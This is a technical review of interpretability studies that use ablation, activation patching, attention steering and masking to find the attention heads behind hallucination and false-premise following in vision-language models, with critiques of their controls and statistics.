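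Kim and colleagues addressed this by removing many different groups of heads and estimating each head's contribution from all the results. The sum of these contributions explained more than 77% of the variation in the answer's score in each of their ten models. Effects estimated this way can be roughly additive, even though the effects of removing heads one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing a group.

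The 20 heads with the highest individual scores are therefore not necessarily the best 20 to remove together. Their scores also come from captions the model had already written. If removing a head lowers the probability of "oven" from 0.40 to 0.25, the model may still write "oven", or it may write "microwave", which could be just as wrong. To test whether removing the heads reduces hallucination, we need to have the model write new captions without them.

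## Tracing causes by copying activations between matched runs

Activation patching replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, with the output the same component produced for a similar input, rather than with zeros or an average. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copies the component's output from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer moves towards the first run's answer, the component carries some of the difference between the two inputs.

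### How activation patching works

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa. A neutral question asks which animal is on the sofa, and the model answers "cat". A misleading question takes for granted that the animal is a dog, and the model answers "dog". To test a head, a researcher would take three steps:

1. Run the neutral question and save the head's output.
2. Run the misleading question and record how strongly the model prefers "cat" to "dog".
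3. Run the misleading question again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and record the preference again.

The usual measure of preference is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one answer minus its score for the other. Researchers often express the result as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{misleading}}{\text{neutral}-\text{misleading}}$$

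If the logit difference is 3 for the neutral question and −1 for the misleading one, and patching the head raises the second value to 0, the patch recovers 1/4 of the gap.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this technique over ablation in most situations. The copied output is closer to what later layers normally receive, and it changes only what differs between the two inputs. A head that helps the model recognise an indoor scene would produce nearly the same output for both questions about the cat, so patching it would have little effect. Zeroing it could change the answer for reasons unrelated to the dog. Patching still disturbs the model, though less than zeroing does, because it combines parts of two runs that never occur together naturally.

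Copying a component's activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one is enough, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still supplies it. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does not repair it.

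An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the head's output. Path patching limits the change to one chosen component. This can distinguish a head that influences the answer directly from one that does so through another head.

Research on vision-language models mostly uses two kinds of matched runs. Some researchers keep the image and change the question, which reveals components that respond to the wording. Others keep the question and corrupt the image, which reveals components that carry visual information.

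### Heads that drive or resist a false premise

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* takes the first approach. The researchers used the MMMC benchmark, which pairs each question that presupposes something the image contradicts with a neutral counterpart. They tested Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

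They measured each model's preference for the false answer with what they call the hallucination advantage:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\log p(y_{\text{false}}\mid x)-\log p(y_{\text{true}}\mid x)$$

For each of 256 pairs of questions, they copied one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run. The head's score is the average amount by which this lowered the advantage:

$$I_h=\frac{1}{256}\sum_x\Big[\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{misleading}})-\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{misleading, head } h\text{ patched}})\Big]$$

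Suppose the advantage is 1.0, which makes the false answer about 2.7 times as likely as the true one. If patching a head lowers the advantage to 0.4, the false answer is only about 1.5 times as likely, and the head's score is 1.0 − 0.4 = +0.6. It is a driving head, because its original output favoured the false answer. If patching another head raises the advantage to 1.3, that head's score is 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3, and it is a resisting head because its original output favoured the true answer.

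The researchers call their method path patching, but they replace a head's whole output and let the change reach all later components. A head's score therefore includes its indirect effects through later heads.

In all five models, the driving scores added up to more than the resisting scores, by a factor of 1.51 on average. The resisting effects were more concentrated, with the top five heads accounting for 27.2% of the resisting total but only 14.0% of the driving total. If the resisting total is set to 1 and the driving total to 1.51, the five strongest resisting heads contribute 0.27 and the five strongest driving heads 0.21, so the strongest resisting heads are individually at least as strong as the strongest driving heads.

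The researchers suggest that this imbalance helps explain why the model follows the false premise over the image. But the driving total may be larger mostly because the premise misled the model. If the heads' effects were additive, the sum of all scores would roughly equal the amount by which the premise raised the hallucination advantage. The driving total would then exceed the resisting total in any model that the premise misleads. The difference in concentration is more informative because it doesn't follow from this argument.

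A driving score can also arise because the patch damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminately disruptive patches tend to make a model's answers less certain. When the model favours the false answer, that alone would lower the hallucination advantage. The researchers' additional test, which zeroed the heads while the model wrote answers to new questions, is therefore important.

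Removing the driving heads made all five models follow the false premise less often, and removing the resisting heads made them follow it more often. Removing an equal number of random heads changed little. This control did not match heads by layer, because the random heads came from the whole model and the driving heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers. However, the resisting heads were in the same range of layers as the driving heads, and removing them had the opposite effect, so the choice of layers is unlikely to explain the result.

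The researchers identified the driving heads using questions that presupposed the wrong object, but removing these heads also reduced premise-following for other kinds of false premise. The reduction was 4.6 to 26.2 percentage points for false objects, 6.9 to 32.4 points for false attributes, and 3.2 to 19.9 points for false relations between objects. On SCI-SemanticConflict, a separate benchmark, it was 4.2 to 18.7 points. The driving heads seem to make models follow false premises in general, although the size of the effect varies widely between models.

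### Removing the driving heads only when there is a conflict

Switching off 30 to 64 heads for every question might harm answers to ordinary questions. The researchers therefore built MACI (Modality-conflict-Aware Causal Intervention), which switches off the driving heads only when it detects a conflict. Its detector is a logistic regression on the average output of 40 resisting heads at the end of the prompt. The detector distinguished conflicting from neutral questions about objects with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95.

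One language model judged all the answers, and a second checked the results. The accuracy columns below show how MACI changed accuracy on neutral questions, in percentage points.

| Model | False premise followed, unmodified | With MACI | Accuracy, first judge | Accuracy, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 24.1% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 26.4% | −0.1 | −2.2 |
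| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 26.2% | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 46.8% | −4.7 | −3.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 67.6% | −6.5 | −1.5 |

The first two columns are from the first judge. Results from the second judge showed similar reductions in premise-following but different losses in accuracy. For LLaVA-7B, accuracy fell by 6.5 points according to one judge and 1.5 according to the other, so the loss for any single model is uncertain. The average loss over the five models was 2.7 points with the first judge and 1.9 with the second.

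MACI reduced premise-following by 0.5 to 4.0 points less than removing the driving heads on every question did, presumably because the detector missed some conflicts. The gap was larger on SCI-SemanticConflict, where MACI reduced premise-following by an average of 7.9 points and removing the heads on every question reduced it by 12.4. The paper does not report accuracy on neutral questions when the heads are always removed, so it is unclear how much accuracy the detector preserves.

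### When the question asks for knowledge instead of the image

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, also kept the image and changed the question, but here the image was the misleading source. They showed models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. They tested five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families, with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

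The models answered the question about the picture well, but their accuracy on the question about usual colours was only 17.7% to 55.7%, because they often gave the colour in the picture instead. When the photograph showed the usual colours, accuracy on that question was above 91%. The image can therefore override the language prior when the object is clearly visible and has an unusual colour.

Lietzow and colleagues searched for the heads involved using only images for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 images per model. They copied each head's output between the two runs, in both directions, and classified the heads by how much of the logit difference this recovered. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads stood out, and most of these were in the second half of the model.

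Most of these were "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards that of the run they came from. Zeroing all of a model's promoting heads (8 to 24) changed 68% to 96% of its knowledge-based answers to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of its picture-based answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default, and that a small set of heads must override this for them to answer from knowledge.

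They describe these heads as both sufficient and necessary for answers from knowledge, but their patching results support only necessity. Copying a single head's output from the picture run into the knowledge run changed 26.9% to 74.0% of answers, so the head's normal output helps sustain answers from knowledge. Copying in the other direction changed at most 2.6% of answers, so that output alone rarely produces an answer from knowledge.

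The effect of removing a single head varies between models. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head changed 58.7% of the answers based on knowledge. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head changed at most 9.4%. In that model, 85.5% of the answers that changed when all 21 promoting heads were removed together stayed the same when the heads were removed one at a time.

In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads put about 0.2 more of their attention on the image when the question was about it. In PaliGemma, the heads' attention to the image hardly changed, but removing them had just as strong an effect, so they evidently copied different information from the same places.

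Lietzow and colleagues repeated the analysis on images from WHOOPS!, a collection of scenes that defy common sense, such as a snowplow clearing sand. They found most of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the heads identified on these images changed 38.1% to 59.3% of answers based on knowledge and 3.7% to 14.3% of those based on the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 suitable examples, and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT. The heads are therefore not specific to colour, but this test also compared a question about the picture with one about what is usual, so the heads may partly respond to the difference in wording.

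### Tracing a correct answer through a noisy image

Researchers can add random noise to the image in one run so that the two runs differ only in the image. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, did this with 500 COCO images and questions about objects present in them. The noise lowered the probability that the model answered "yes". They then copied one component's output from the clear-image run into the noisy run and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

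The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. Each run restored the whole attention module, the whole feed-forward network or the hidden state in a single layer, for one of seven groups of tokens. These groups included the image tokens that showed the object, the object's name in the question and the last token of the prompt.

Restoring the activations of the middle layers' attention modules at the last token, from which the model generates its answer, recovered much of the probability. Attention from this token to the object's image tokens and to its name also rose sharply at about layer 15. Li and colleagues infer that this is where the model combines the question with information from the image. Because they restored whole attention modules, the result doesn't show which heads do this.

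Intermediate representation injection (IRI), which is based on these results, adds the outputs of a few influential layers to those of later layers at the last token. These outputs all come from the same run, so the method needs no second image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, IRI lowered CHAIRs from 52.8 to 34.6 and barely slowed the model down, while object recall rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%.

On the adversarial split of POPE, IRI raised the F1 score from 77.6 to 84.2. But the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 7B model had already scored 84.2 in its developers' own evaluation, so much of this gain may come from a weak baseline. The caption result is more convincing because recall did not fall.

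IRI's success is only partial evidence for the causal tracing. Applying IRI only to the first ten layers removed all of its benefit on POPE, and applying it only to the last ten removed most of the benefit, which suggests that the middle layers are important. But ignoring the recovery rates when weighting the layers lowered accuracy by less than a point. The tracing also used only objects that were in the image, so it shows how a model reaches a correct "yes" but not how it invents an object.

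### Two pathways for correct and hallucinated answers

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of patching to hallucinated answers. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, InternVL3-8B, and InternVL3-14B, each on 1,000 questions from the adversarial split of POPE. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to about chance, then restored one attention component or feed-forward network at a time.

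Liu and colleagues compared each component's effect when the model correctly denied that an absent object was in the image with its effect when the model wrongly affirmed it. Between 26 and 48 components per model showed a clear difference. The researchers call those with a more positive effect on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with a more positive effect on hallucinated answers the hallucination pathway. The components are whole attention parts and feed-forward networks, so the hallucination pathway is not a list of individual hallucination heads like those found by ablation.

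Restoring the grounding components usually favoured the correct answer when the model was right, with 61% to 83% of individual effects positive. When the model hallucinated, only 21% to 33% were positive, and on average restoring the same components favoured the false answer in all five models. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the visual evidence is still present, but that the representations that normally carry it have come to reflect the model's predictions from sources other than the image.

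A simpler explanation is that patching moves the noisy run towards the clear-image run, whatever the model answered there. Suppose a component carries the model's decision, and the logit difference in favour of the correct "no" is 0.5 in the noisy run.

| Answer with the clear image | Logit difference, clear image | Noisy image | After restoring the component | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("no") | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
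| Hallucinated ("yes") | −2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The component passes on the decision both times. The change of sign shows that these components are involved in producing the wrong answer, but not that they have stopped carrying visual evidence or that the language prior now determines their output.

Liu and colleagues also found strong redundancy. Restoring a whole pathway had, on average, only 32% of the summed sizes of its components' individual effects. Some of this may be real duplication, but the ratio also falls when components have opposite effects. If one component changes the logit difference by +1 and another by −1, restoring both may change nothing, although neither duplicates the other. The ratio also falls when components work in sequence, because restoring a late component also restores what it had received from earlier ones, so the sum counts the same contribution more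 than once.

### What suppressing the hallucination pathway does

Liu and colleagues tested whether the hallucination pathway matters in normal use by reducing its components' outputs to a half or a quarter while the model answered questions about a clear image. In LLaVA-1.6 they suppressed only the ten strongest of the pathway's 30 components, because suppressing all of them lowered accuracy by 9 points. They chose the settings on a separate set of questions.

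The table shows results on the adversarial split of POPE. If half of the questions are about objects that are present, as is standard for POPE, the last column (the share of real objects denied) equals twice the error rate minus the share of absent objects affirmed.

| Model | Absent objects affirmed | Accuracy | Real objects denied (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 12% → 26% |
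| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 8% → 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 15% → 22% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 9% → 15% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 18% → 20% |

In Llama-3.2-Vision, suppression removed 76% of the hallucinated answers with almost no loss of accuracy, but it more than doubled the share of real objects that the model said were absent. Accuracy did not rise in any of the five models, so false "no" answers increased by at least as much as false "yes" answers fell. Suppression may simply have made the models more inclined to answer "no".

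Liu and colleagues ran two controls. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen components in three of the models increased hallucination by 0.7 to 7.2 points, so the choice of components matters. Switching off the grounding pathway entirely reduced accuracy to chance in all five models.

In InternVL3-14B, halving the grounding pathway's outputs reduced hallucination from 20% to 8% and raised accuracy from 87% to 89% on 100 questions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the two pathways are less distinct in function than their names imply.

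Liu and colleagues then applied the same settings to AMBER's questions about attributes and relations. Suppression reduced hallucinated relations by 36% to 47% in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision, but by 6% or less in the other two models. For attributes, only Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B improved noticeably, by 23% and 17%. The researchers conclude that errors about relations share some causes with invented objects, while errors about attributes mostly have different causes.

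The correct answer to all the AMBER questions they used was "no", so a model that said "no" more often would also have improved. A general preference for "no" should have helped with attributes too, so the weaker result there is some evidence for a more specific effect. But the models may have been more confident in their wrong answers about attributes, in which case the same push towards "no" would have changed fewer of them. Including questions whose correct answer is "yes" would help separate these explanations.

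### Which conclusions depend on the choice of matched runs

The components that patching identifies depend on how the two runs differ. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding random noise to the input with swapping one word for another in text-only models. In GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different sets of heads for the same task. One head that helps the model on normal sentences appeared harmful when noise was used.

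Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise does more than remove information. The model again had to name the person who receives something in a sentence that mentions two people. Some heads normally attend strongly to that name, but noise made them divide their attention almost equally between the two names. Restoring the earlier heads that guide this attention fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a word swap, but recovered only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently disturbed other parts of the process.

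The two studies that added noise to images may have the same problem. A model was probably never trained on image tokens as noisy as those Liu and colleagues used, so some components in the pathways they found may be ones that help the model recover from noise. Their suppression test avoids this problem because it used clear images, but it tests the pathway only as a whole. Replacing an image with a similar one that lacks a single object, such as a fork, would be a more natural contrast, because models are trained on many photographs without that object.

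Changing the question avoids unnatural inputs but restricts what a study can find. Lietzow and colleagues showed this by repeating their analysis with the same question and two versions of the image, one in the usual colour and one recoloured. The original analysis had also identified 61% of the heads found this way, yet removing the new promoting heads had very different effects.

| Model | Heads found by changing the question: knowledge / picture answers changed | Heads found by changing the image: knowledge / picture answers changed |
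|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads found by changing the image mattered more for answers about the picture than for answers from knowledge, the reverse of the original pattern. Lietzow and colleagues still consider visual answers more robust, because even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in their main experiment. They may be right, but the claim that visual answers hardly depend on any small set of heads holds only for heads found by changing the question. They acknowledge that their main result may partly reflect how the models process the two prompts, and propose varying the question and image together.

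How a study measures the model's preference for an answer can also affect the results. Li and colleagues measured the probability of "yes", while the other three studies used differences between the scores or log-probabilities of two answers. Zhang and Nanda found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If noise has already reduced that answer's probability to 3%, a harmful component can lower it by at most three percentage points. A map of recovered probability is therefore better at finding components that help than resisting or harmful ones.

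### A false premise is not an invented object

When a question mentions a dog that isn't in the image, an attention head can copy "dog" from the prompt into the answer. Adding a nonexistent oven to a caption is a different kind of mistake. The prompt doesn't mention an oven, so the word must come from how the model processed the image, from its learned associations with kitchens, or from the text it has already generated.

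The heads involved seem to differ too. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, removing the heads that pass on a false number barely changed accuracy on POPE. The driving heads in the modality-conflict study promote a false premise in much the same way, and that study did not test them on free captions, so we can't assume they are the hallucination heads that ablation identifies in captions.

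The two failures may still share a cause. Janus-Pro and Qwen2-VL were more likely to accept a false number when they had been less confident in the true one (correlations of 0.46 and 0.37), though the correlation was only 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision. Uncertainty about the image could also make a model more likely to invent an object. But a head that copies a false word from the prompt would be only one of several ways such uncertainty leads to errors.

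Activation patching is harder to use on objects that a model invents in a caption, because there is no obvious matched run. If the model invented an oven and a researcher edited a real one into the photograph, the model might write "oven" in both runs, leaving little difference to trace. A better pair might be the same photograph with and without whatever suggested the oven, but the researcher would first have to identify it.

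## Whether the model needs the heads that attend to the image

Besides removing a head or copying its output, researchers can leave it in place and change only what it attends to. In attention steering, they force a set of heads to attend to one region of the image and check whether the answer changes to match that region. In masking, they prevent the heads from attending to the image and check whether the model still answers correctly.

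A set of heads can pass one test and fail the other. Forcing some heads to attend to one corner of the image may change the answer even if the model normally gets its information through other heads. The model may also need a set of heads even though forcing them alone to attend to one corner doesn't redirect the answer, because all the other heads still attend to the whole image.

### Gaze heads and steering

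Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads that attend to whatever part of an image the model is describing. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads, strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. They then measured how much attention each head sent from the last token of the prompt to the panel in question:

$$\text{gaze score}_h=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_h(k,k)$$

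Here A_h(k, j) is the head's attention to panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head that puts 0.3 of its attention on whichever panel the question is about scores 0.3, while one that always puts 0.3 on the first panel scores 0.05.

Gandikota and Bau steered the 100 highest-scoring heads by adding 10,000 to the attention scores of the tokens in a target panel and subtracting 10,000 from those in the other panels. They then asked the steered model for the main event in the strip, and another language model chose the panel that best matched the answer. It chose the target panel in 83.1% of 3,000 cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Steering 100 localization heads in the same way reached 60.2%, and steering all 1,152 heads produced gibberish.

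Steering also worked on COCO photographs, where the model named the object in the target area 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when random heads were steered. It worked less well in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where accuracy on the comics peaked at 39.0%.

The main control for the comics was a single set of 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35, which reached 14.6% accuracy. But when Gandikota and Bau drew the control heads from those with below-median gaze scores, accuracy was 38.6%, more than twice chance. The apparent advantage of gaze heads therefore depends partly on which random heads they are compared with.

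Gaze heads also seem to handle only one step in describing a strip. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified separate sets of heads for several steps. Of the 32 heads it found for reading a panel, 23 were among the 100 gaze heads, compared with at most a quarter of the heads in each of the other sets.

### Visual retrieval heads and removal

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the coordinates of a box around an object. They scored each head by how much attention it sent from the answer tokens to the image tokens inside the true box. They call the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads, by analogy with the retrieval heads in text-only models.

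They then removed the top 20 heads. The table shows how many RefCOCO objects four of their eleven models located correctly.

| Model | Unmodified | 20 random heads removed | 20 visual retrieval heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 86.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.1% |

Without these heads, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote correctly formatted coordinates in most cases, but for the wrong place, so removing them had not simply broken the model. Removing the heads also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on other tasks, from 74.8% to 51.0% on questions about attributes such as colour and from 63.0% to 47.7% on MMStar. Removing random heads changed these scores by half a point or less.

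Park and colleagues call this masking, but they set each head's whole output to zero. This also removed whatever the heads copied from the text, so it's unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from losing the image. Like the steering result, the result also relies on a comparison with a single random set.

### Twelve sets of heads and two tests

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied steering and masking to the same sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They point out that gaze heads and visual retrieval heads come from variants of the same score:

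$$\text{discovery score}_h=\underset{\text{examples}}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{t\in T}\alpha_h(q,t)}{\text{number of positions in }Q}$$

where α_h(q, t) is the weight that head h puts on token t when it works at token q. T is the set of image tokens in the target region, and Q is the set of positions at which the researchers measure attention. Anyone using the score has to make three choices:

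- the question, which can name a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or an object ("Find the truck.");
- the positions in Q, which can be the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the answer;
- the images, which were strips of either comic panels or COCO photographs.

Kadir and Sonntag tried all 12 combinations and took the top 100 heads from each. Gaze heads correspond to asking about position and measuring attention at the last token. Visual retrieval heads correspond to asking about objects and measuring attention at the answer's tokens. Changing only the tokens at which attention was measured typically replaced about half of the heads.

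For the steering test, they used a grid of four photographs, each corresponding to one answer option. They steered the heads once towards the photograph for the correct option c and once towards that for a wrong option d, and compared the probability of c:

$$\text{steering score}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(c\mid\text{steered to }c)-P(c\mid\text{steered to }d)\big]$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.70 when the heads attend to the right photograph and 0.55 when they attend to the wrong one, the score is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. The subtraction cancels side effects that don't depend on the direction of steering. The probability comes from the model's next-token predictions for the four letters, so no second model has to judge the answers.

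For the masking test, they asked which of four things a photograph showed, and prevented the heads from attending to any image token. They repeated the test with an unrelated photograph that showed none of the four:

$$\text{necessity score}=\text{drop in }P(c)\text{ with the right image}-\text{drop in }P(c)\text{ with the unrelated image}$$

Masking one set of heads lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.883 with the right image, and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 with an unrelated image. The necessity score is the drop with the right image minus the drop with the unrelated one, or 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

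### Comparing a set with many random sets

Kadir and Sonntag compared every set with at least 20 sets of layer-matched random heads. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the set under test, its rank p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the tested set beats all of them by a wide margin. When 12 sets are tested, one may do well by luck, so the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, which gives 0.57. With 250 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/251, or about 0.004, and the corrected value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Kadir and Sonntag therefore used 250 random sets for the two most promising sets of heads.

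The table shows the scores for all 12 sets. The first number in each pair is for heads found on comics, and the second is for heads found on COCO photographs.

| Question about | Attention measured at | Necessity score | Steering score | Rank p for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.009 / −0.002 | −0.003 / 0.159 | 0.43 / 0.38 |
| Position | Question | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.139 / 0.169 | 0.33 / 0.24 |
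| Position | Answer | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.033 / 0.073 | 0.24 / 0.43 |
| Object | Last token | 0.002 / −0.002 | −0.303 / −0.132 | 1.00 / 0.81 |
| Object | Question | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.173 / 0.148 | 0.14 / 0.43 |
| Object | Answer | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.078 / 0.102 | 0.62 / 0.43 |

### Which heads the model needs

The two sets of heads that attend to an object from the tokens of a question about it had by far the highest necessity scores, 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the average of their 250 random sets. The random sets all scored close to zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.007, so even a modest effect would be many standard deviations above their average. With the 100 heads masked, the model still gave the correct answer a probability of 0.88, so it uses these heads but can mostly do without them on an easy question.

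Kadir and Sonntag found larger effects in a harder test. They again used grids of four photographs, but hid only one from the heads, either the one with the answer or another of the same size. For all eight sets of heads found from attention at the question or the answer, hiding the answer's photograph lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.18 to 0.38 more than hiding another one. Graying out the photograph for the whole model made a difference of 0.716, so these sets accounted for 25% to 53% of the possible effect. For the four sets found from attention at the last token, including gaze heads, the difference was at most 0.007.

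General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this result. Kadir and Sonntag also masked whole layers, heads that attend mostly to text, and random sets of up to 400 heads, and none of these had a necessity score above 0.025.

The amount of attention to the image doesn't explain the results either. The 100 heads with the most image attention had a necessity score of −0.002, even though they included 38 to 48 heads from each of the four sets identified by attention at the question. The model evidently didn't need those shared heads as long as the rest of each set could still attend to the image.

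However, Kadir and Sonntag measured image attention for this comparison only at the last token of the prompt, where attention had already proved a poor guide. They used the same measurement for a second set of controls, which were random heads matched on both layer and image attention. They did not test the heads with the most image attention at the question's tokens, so the amount of attention there could still explain part of the necessity effect.

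The token positions where Kadir and Sonntag masked heads mattered as much as which heads they masked. For the object-and-question heads found on COCO photographs, the necessity score was 0.000 when they masked only at the last token and 0.140 when they masked only at the earlier text tokens after the image. Presumably, other heads at the last token could get the visual information from text positions that had already received it.

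The test may understate how useful gaze heads are, because it requires only a single letter, which the model can choose using information it gathered while processing the question. In a long caption, the model may need to attend to the image again for each new object, so heads that are unnecessary for choosing a letter could be important there.

The main result held in smaller and older models. The object-and-question heads found on COCO had necessity scores of 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B, higher than all 20 random sets in each model. Kadir and Sonntag also tested five other models. In each, they tested five sets of heads found from attention at the question or the answer. Each of the 25 sets scored higher than a random set, but was compared with only one.

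There were exceptions to the finding that models don't need the heads found from attention at the last token. In Qwen3.5-9B, one set of these heads had a necessity score of 0.223, about the same as the other sets. The masking tests didn't include LLaVA-1.5, which much of the research on hallucination relies on.

### Why random heads steered equally well

None of the 12 sets of heads steered the answer significantly better than its layer-matched random heads. For example, the object-and-question heads found on COCO had a steering score of 0.148, and their random sets averaged 0.147. Two of the 12 sets moved the answer away from the photograph they were forced to attend to.

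Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, although each had the same number of heads per layer as the set it was matched to. A researcher who drew just one random set for comparison could find that almost any set of heads steers much better than random heads, or much worse.

This doesn't refute the 83.1% that Gandikota and Bau reported, because they asked an open question about a comic strip, while Kadir and Sonntag asked for a letter. On a separate suite of 11 tasks, heads found with the gaze-head method steered slightly better than random heads (0.139 against 0.102), but this comparison again used only one random set. To find out how unusual 83.1% is, someone would have to repeat the comic-strip test with many random sets.

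The strength of the steering is a more serious limitation. Adding β to the attention scores of one region and subtracting it from the rest of the image changes the ratios between attention weights as follows:

$$\frac{\text{region}}{\text{text}}\;\to\;e^{\beta}\,\frac{\text{region}}{\text{text}},\qquad \frac{\text{region}}{\text{rest of image}}\;\to\;e^{2\beta}\,\frac{\text{region}}{\text{rest of image}}$$

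With β = 3, attention to the region increases by a factor of about 20 relative to the text and about 400 relative to the rest of the image. With β = 10,000, the value used in both studies, the heads put almost no attention on the text, so they lose access to the question as well as to the other photographs. This might explain why intervening on random heads changed the answers so much and so unpredictably.

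In a small trial with β = 3, the two sets of object-and-question heads had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while the random sets compared with them averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Heads that the gaze-head method found on comics also scored higher than their random sets (0.308 against −0.134), but those it found on COCO did not. Kadir and Sonntag used only five random sets for each comparison, so no p-value could be below 1/6, but the differences are large enough that weaker steering may well distinguish these heads from random ones. The claim that random heads steer equally well is well supported only for the extreme setting.

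### What a head contributes and where it attends

Both tests start from heads that someone has selected by their attention. When models named the main object in a photograph, Kim and colleagues instead estimated each head's contribution to the answer, a method they call head attribution. For each photograph, they cut off a random 75% of heads from the image 10,000 times and fitted a linear model to the results:

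$$\hat{\pi}(x)=b+\sum_h\theta_h x_h$$

Here x_h is 1 if head h has access to the image and 0 if it does not. π̂ is the predicted score of the right answer, on a scale where 0 is the score when no head has access and 1 is the score when all do. The coefficient θ_h is head h's contribution. If θ_h is 0.08, giving that head access to the image raises the predicted score by 0.08, whichever other heads have access.

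Kim and colleagues cut a head off from the image by replacing the image's keys and values with averages from 100 other photographs. The head can still attend to the image but gets no information specific to it. This is cleaner than masking, which pushes all of a head's attention onto the text.

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its image attention in any of their ten models. In the LLaVA models, for example, many early-layer heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little. This agrees with the necessity score of about zero for the heads with the most image attention. It is also consistent with the high scores of the object-and-question heads, because Kadir and Sonntag selected those heads by their attention to the relevant region, while Kim and colleagues counted attention to the whole image.

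Attention was a better guide to which parts of the image mattered. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each image token contributed in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with attention. But they calculated this attention from the heads that mattered most, weighting each head by its contribution. An attention map is therefore more informative once we know which heads to look at.

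Head attribution also shows why it is hard to prove that a model needs a particular set of heads. Kim and colleagues restored access to the image one head at a time, starting with the largest contributor, until the answer's score was back to 80% of normal. They then started from the intact model and removed access in the same order until the score fell below 20%. This took many more heads than restoring the score did, especially in larger models. A small set of heads can therefore be enough to produce the answer without being necessary for it.

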